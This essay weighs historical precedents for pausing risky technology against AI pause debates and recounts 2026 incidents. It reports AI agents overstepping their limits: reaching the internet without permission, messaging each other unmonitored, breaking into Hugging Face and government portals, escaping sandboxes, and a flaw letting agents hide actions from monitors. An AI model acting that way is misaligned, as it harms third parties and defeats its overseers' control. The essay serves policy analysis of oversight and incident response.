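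France had not joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Weapons designers on both sides had kept working during the moratorium, so they had new designs ready to test. In October the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. About 178 tests took place in 1962, more than in any other year. Of these cases, this rebound is the closest parallel to the compute overhang that some people fear after an AI pause.

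The 1963 test ban treaty barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which ended most fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a ban covering all nuclear tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not come into force.

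### The ozone agreements

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage.

An international agreement to limit CFCs took much longer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the delegates did not base the protocol on the Antarctic findings, because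 scientists had not yet established what was causing the loss.

The Montreal Protocol was weak at first. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level and required a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. But members also had to review the evidence at least every four years. If they could not agree unanimously on tighter limits for the chemicals it already covered, a two-thirds majority could impose them without a new treaty. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

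CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the damage continued long after governments acted. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

### Virus research after COVID

Nate Soares bases much of his argument about warning shots on COVID, which he saw as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he advised people to do whatever they could to get governments to respond sensibly to biological risks. By 2022, no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research was in sight, and he thought these efforts had achieved "approximately nothing".

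US policy has since changed a good deal. In May 2024 the White House published rules that required special review for more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's policy, gave them an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

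On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the previous administration for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. Within two days, NIH refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and said it would suspend funding for existing work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

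Deciding what to allow took much longer. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, and they took 441. Reason (2025) reported in September that there were signs NIH was still funding risky research. One adviser who had reviewed drafts of the policy told the magazine he was very disappointed that it had not appeared.

On 20 July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread, resist treatment or infect new species (United States Government, 2026). The ban applies only if the change could seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

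Experiments that only might have such a result are still allowed if a new review body decides that they fall outside the ban. Researchers must keep checking their work, and if an experiment turns out to fall within the ban, they must stop immediately and tell the government within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report such an experiment can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The new federal policy on gain-of-function research is much like a conditional pause, and it depends on a definition that may be hard to apply. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of dangerous agents and types of experiment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that institutions now have to distinguish a substantial risk of a dangerous result from the mere potential for one. Lipsitch thought officials could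 apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

The ban also has large gaps. It applies only to federally funded research, and it mostly exempts researchers who design new agents on a computer without making them. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law, a point that the law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated in November.

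Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension that began in 2025 ends once federal agencies have published their guidance, due in mid-November 2026, and set up the review body. Officials can then reconsider the suspended projects under the new rules.

### Whether COVID bears Soares out

Soares was mostly right in 2022, and one reader of his essay added that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill. But his "approximately nothing" no longer describes the United States, which has suspended and then banned federal funding for some of the research he had in mind, in large part because of COVID. There is still no worldwide ban, and American companies can still legally do such work with their own money.

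The delay is the best evidence for his pessimism. The US government suspended funding 62 months after the World Health Organization called COVID a pandemic, and banned it after 76 months. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would double about 15 times in 62 months. Another reader of the essay pointed out that campaigners outside the effective altruism movement normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years. By that standard the response to COVID was not unusually slow, but an AI pause might have to come much faster.

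COVID is also a poor test of how governments respond to a clear warning. People still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so they could also disagree about whether the pandemic was a warning about laboratory research. Governments might respond more quickly to a disaster that everyone could trace to an AI system. Soares exaggerated how little a warning can achieve, but the record supports his advice not to depend on one.

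### Whether one stop makes another easier

Several of these cases fit Katja Grace's claim that a first pause makes a second more likely. The US government or the researchers it funds have stopped dangerous virus experiments three times since 2012. The first stop covered one kind of flu, the second three groups of viruses, and the third could apply to any biological agent. Governments also tightened the Montreal Protocol's CFC limits in 1990 and 1992.

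Biologists also returned to the example of 1974. In 2012 members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board compared the argument over bird flu to Asilomar. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, joined a call to discourage anyone from altering human embryos to produce children with inheritable genetic changes. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it anyway, so the precedent did not guarantee that everyone would comply.

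None of this proves that the first stop caused the next. A government worried enough to stop once may stop again because it is still worried. Each virus pause also followed a new alarm, and without COVID there might have been no third pause. The ozone agreements support Grace's argument better because the Montreal Protocol included a procedure for tightening the limits, and governments used it.

Nuclear testing fits her claim less well. The 1958 moratorium collapsed and led to a record number of tests, though the talks that began with it eventually produced the 1963 treaty. That treaty ended most fallout, the main reason the public had objected to testing, and so may have delayed a complete ban. An early AI pause that dealt only with visible harms could similarly weaken support for a broader one.

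The 2014 funding pause gives little support to Tom Davidson's worry that people would refuse a second pause if nothing useful came out of the first. It lasted three years and led to a review system that critics found inadequate, yet a broader suspension followed less than eight years later. However, few people outside the laboratories noticed the 2014 pause, while an AI pause could affect investors and perhaps the whole economy.

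### Whether a stop needs a near-disaster

Some of these pauses and bans began without an accident to prompt them. Biologists paused gene splicing because of a possible danger, and flu researchers paused their work because two successful experiments had frightened people. The United States banned CFC spray cans based on a theory. In all three cases, those who stopped gave up fairly little and could act without a rival's agreement.

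The international limits came only after visible harm. The nuclear powers stopped testing after fallout had made people ill, and they agreed on a treaty nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments signed the Vienna Convention before they knew about the hole in the ozone layer, but agreed to limit CFCs only after they learned of it. These are only two examples, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. A frightening event was also not enough by itself, since the three governments took more than four years after the Bikini test to stop testing.

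No government or group of scientists began its pause just below a danger level it had identified beforehand, as supporters of a late AI pause want to do. The gene-splicing pause began early, and the danger turned out to be small. The other pauses began when the bombs, CFCs or modified flu viruses already existed. This is only weak evidence against a well-timed late pause, because nobody in these cases had tried to arrange one.

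### How far the comparison goes

Six stops are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Four were in biology, and three of those were part of a single dispute about risky virus research. The six are also famous because someone did stop, and failed attempts are easier to forget. In October 1949, for example, the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build one. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and the United States exploded its first such device less than three years later. Including more failures like this would make early stops look much harder to achieve.

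Most of these restrictions also threatened far less money than an AI pause would. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of sales at DuPont, the largest manufacturer, which expected to sell substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their AI models, and a pause would stop them from building the more capable models that would normally replace their current ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about nuclear weapons in a passage that one of Soares's readers quoted. He thought it had helped that few countries could obtain uranium and build the equipment to enrich it. But he said nuclear bombs, unlike AI, did not produce "streams of gold" that grew until they suddenly destroyed the world at some unpredictable point. He would have been more hopeful about a few great powers controlling AI if more powerful systems did not produce more wealth than weaker ones.

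## Warning signs and pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both make their money by selling better AI models, but in 2026 each paused some of its own work because of the risks. The pauses lasted only weeks, but they partly test what supporters of late and early pauses predict. Supporters of a late pause expect clearer evidence of danger to make companies and governments more willing to stop, while supporters of an early pause expect people to miss or misread the evidence and to act on it too slowly.

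### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. To see what the agents could do, OpenAI had given them difficult hacking problems and switched off some safeguards. Agents that could not solve their problems looked for the answers elsewhere. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

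The trouble had begun two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message an agent left for other agents in a shared software store to 12 May. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and the agents' message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

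The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had another internal alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes how OpenAI then discovered its own part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

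OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents 9 days after it began, and told the public a day later. But 60 days passed between the first known unauthorised internet access and the end of the model's training. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 40 percent in 60 days. That is much less than they would grow during a two-year treaty negotiation, but this delay happened within a single company that could have stopped without anyone else's permission.

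The main problem was that the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand how much the agents' messages mattered. Someone at the company had seen the messages in May, and others had linked the June alert to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, since each of the signs at OpenAI could pass on its own for an ordinary security fault.

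OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had predicted that companies would respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour became rare. OpenAI expanded that kind of training, but also locked away the research model's files and stopped work on other models derived from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares had also expected weaker systems to misbehave clumsily before stronger ones misbehaved and hid it well. These agents were clumsy, and some wrote in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. OpenAI could read this reasoning afterwards, so the incident shows little about how a company would cope with a model that hid its intentions.

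### Incidents that took longer to emerge

The Hugging Face attack was the best known of many incidents. OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some agents had been collecting data from US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that they went beyond their tasks and found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. In June, agents had also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, but the government did not learn of this until September.

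Anthropic had similar failures. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported the company's disclosure that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, first in April. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure in September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July, to the public | 8 to 10 days |
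| Access to a Medicare portal | June | September, to the government | 2 to 4 months |
| Break-ins by Claude models at three organisations | From April | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | By 25 September, to the public | Up to 5 days |

OpenAI may have reported the July attack quickly because Hugging Face had already made it public. The longer delays are a problem for any plan to pause after a serious incident, because governments would depend on the developer to notice, understand and report it. American biologists who accidentally carry out a banned experiment must now tell the government within 24 hours. If AI companies had followed the same rule, officials could have known about the earliest incidents in the spring, provided the companies had noticed them.

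A warning can also come from a discovery that harms nobody. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. It still alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article.

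### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The research model behind the July attack may have learned some of its behaviour this way. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August.

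| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Less risky training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training its most capable models and using them with tools | Tests of its own defences | 11 days |
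| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The first stage of training its next leading model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its first pause. Engineers separated risky experiments from the internet and from one another, and extended automated monitoring to many more of them. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI moved its safety research into the new environments first, while many other projects waited.

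This is some evidence against a prediction by one of Katja Grace's readers that nobody would use a pause for anything valuable to safety. But the repairs were incomplete. On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped onto the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That does not rule out a more difficult route.

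OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, decided when it had met them, and told the public 22 days later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group of safety researchers, published the results of a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the fixes. Competing companies or countries would need much stronger evidence before trusting one another about when a pause could safely end.

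On 28 September, Reuters reported a *Wall Street Journal* story that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what its instructions allowed. The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI had already built it and could continue to study it.

Of these cases, Anthropic's November decision comes closest to a planned pause. The company delayed the start of pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, and he promised a longer one if safeguards were not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to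 safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It announced all this eleven days after its shares began trading, in a public offering that raised $81.3 billion. Michael Dickens had expected commercial pressure to make such decisions much harder, but a six-week delay is also a small sacrifice.

### Whether one pause prevented another

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company, at least, can have more than one chance to pause. The September pause covered more than the August one and began much faster. In the summer, OpenAI took 60 days from the first unauthorised internet access to stop training the model responsible, but in September it stopped on the day of the incident. The monitoring and the rules for stopping work that it introduced in August may have helped, which would support Grace's claim that a first pause leaves in place the tools and procedures for a second.

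The August pause had also failed to prevent another escape. Tom Davidson worried that people would refuse a second pause if they saw nothing useful come from the first, but in this case the first pause's failure was the reason for pausing again.

But OpenAI could make these decisions without persuading voters, a legislature or a rival government, and the pauses delayed it fairly little. Together they lasted about 25 days. Assuming a four-month doubling time, even a complete halt to OpenAI's progress for that long would have left its models' time horizons only about 13 percent shorter. A company willing to make two short pauses might still refuse to pause for a year.

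The pauses also provide little evidence about saving up a lead. OpenAI stopped alone each time, so its rivals could use those weeks to catch up or move further ahead. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its pauses later in the year were therefore voluntary exceptions to a weaker policy.

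### The government's restrictions in June

In June the US government placed controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One of Grace's readers also mentioned a government request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. Another wrote that an unresolved dispute over export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model was creating uncertainty for everyone working on the most advanced AI.

These restrictions amounted at most to a pause in releasing new models, and the readers disagreed about whether that was useful. One called a pause on release without a pause on development "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought the effects roughly cancelled out, because delaying a release slightly reduces a company's incentive to build the next model but also lets far fewer outsiders examine the current one.

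Events inside OpenAI support the critics. Its agents were already getting onto the internet without permission in late May, and by the end of June they had taken control of the shared software store. The model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, so a government ban on all new AI products that month would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 by late August, so any delay to that model was also short.

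The June restrictions support the argument that a government can act on AI without waiting years for a treaty. It can find the few companies that build the leading models and tell them what not to sell. But stopping development would require inspectors to see work that companies normally keep secret, and in this case OpenAI's own leaders had not understood what their agents were doing.

### Company leaders ask to slow down

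In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compared politicians to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that Congress could take several years to act, during which AI might become vastly more powerful. But he also wrote that earlier action had been difficult because AI's largest effects had not yet appeared, so few policymakers took them seriously and nobody knew enough about them to write good rules. Anthropic and others had therefore asked for measures that would make it easier to react quickly later, such as laws requiring companies to share information.

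His account gives some support to both sides of the timing debate. Governments seem to need visible evidence before they act, as those who want to wait have argued. They are also slow to act once they have it, which is the main argument for starting early.

By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made conditional promises. A protest organiser who replied to Grace's essay quoted Anthropic as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI had written that it expected coordination, including slowing the most advanced development, to become more important. The organiser believed a protest had helped bring about these promises, particularly at OpenAI, but said the reasons had to stay private.

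In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. The letter has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately.

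The signatories wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", but did not say that the time to slow down had arrived. People who want an early pause and people who want a late one can both accept this position. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

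On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies now had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He hoped this would gain an extra year or two. One of his two main reasons was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. Competition and the wish for profit kept them from doing so, so the companies' proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation.

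On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he still considered halting or temporarily pausing AI development both hard to achieve and undesirable, but thought companies should now slow down to a speed at which they could proceed safely. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes his comparison with the most treacherous stretch of a road, where a driver has to slow down as well as steer in the right direction.

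He asked for laws with five main elements:

- Companies would have to assess a leading model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would have to publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
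- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a stated capability level would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training or release.

The last of these is a conditional pause written into law. The waiting period would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose a company finishes a new leading model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. If a wait of 60 to 90 days added its full length to every cycle, progress would be 33 to 43 percent slower. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which would slow progress by about 10 percent on the same assumption. The true effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model in the meantime. The wait would still give human researchers a chance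 to examine each new model before it helped build the next one.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. This is also a conditional pause, and it could begin early or late depending on where governments set the first limit.

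Others thought these proposals were too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz called even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objected to its strategy of racing to build superintelligence while trying to raise standards across the industry. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees reportedly believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

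### How governments responded

President Trump did not agree that it was time to slow down. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that he had promised never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and the government has no legal power to enforce it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, later called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could afford to comply but those building many small models could not. Amodei's proposals partly address this objection because they cover only companies working at or near the level of the most capable models. But the objection shows that when the industry's leaders campaign for a slowdown,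 opponents can accuse them of wanting to keep out competitors.

Ya Libnan wrote that the eleven weeks between Amodei's September and November essays passed without new laws or real enforcement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea.

In September, Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold regular exchanges about AI, and Axios reported that the US government had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government promised to slow development. The incident channel could help in an emergency, but only if a developer had noticed the incident and told its government.

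### Whether the evidence changed minds quickly enough

Company leaders were more willing to slow down by the end of the year. In 2023 several had signed the statement on extinction but not the letter asking for a pause. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest companies were asking for legal limits on their own work, and two of those companies had interrupted that work. This is roughly what Carl Shulman and others who favour waiting to pause would have expected.

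The Hugging Face attack was only one cause. Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as a main reason. Huamani and Chan noted that the companies' agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had publicly warned of the threat to humanity. Anthropic said no incident had caused its six-week delay. People who were already worried may have used the attack to support a case they had been making for years, much as Yudkowsky and Soares thought officials might use a minor disaster.

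The evidence changed US policy much less. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Congress had passed no law in response, and the president still opposed slowing down. In 2014, by comparison, the US government stopped funding some virus research four months after a possible anthrax exposure, though that research wasn't earning anyone billions of dollars. American officials had acted faster in June to restrict new AI models, but they did not restrict research inside the companies.

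Whether the response was fast enough depends on who would have to stop. By September, OpenAI could halt most of its riskiest work in a day, so it could plausibly carry out a short, late pause alone if it recognised the danger. A pause of a year or more would need its competitors to stop too, which would probably take an agreement between governments. If September's talks with China turned into treaty negotiations and moved as quickly as those for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would take effect in October 2028. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would by then be about 76 times what it was when the talks began.
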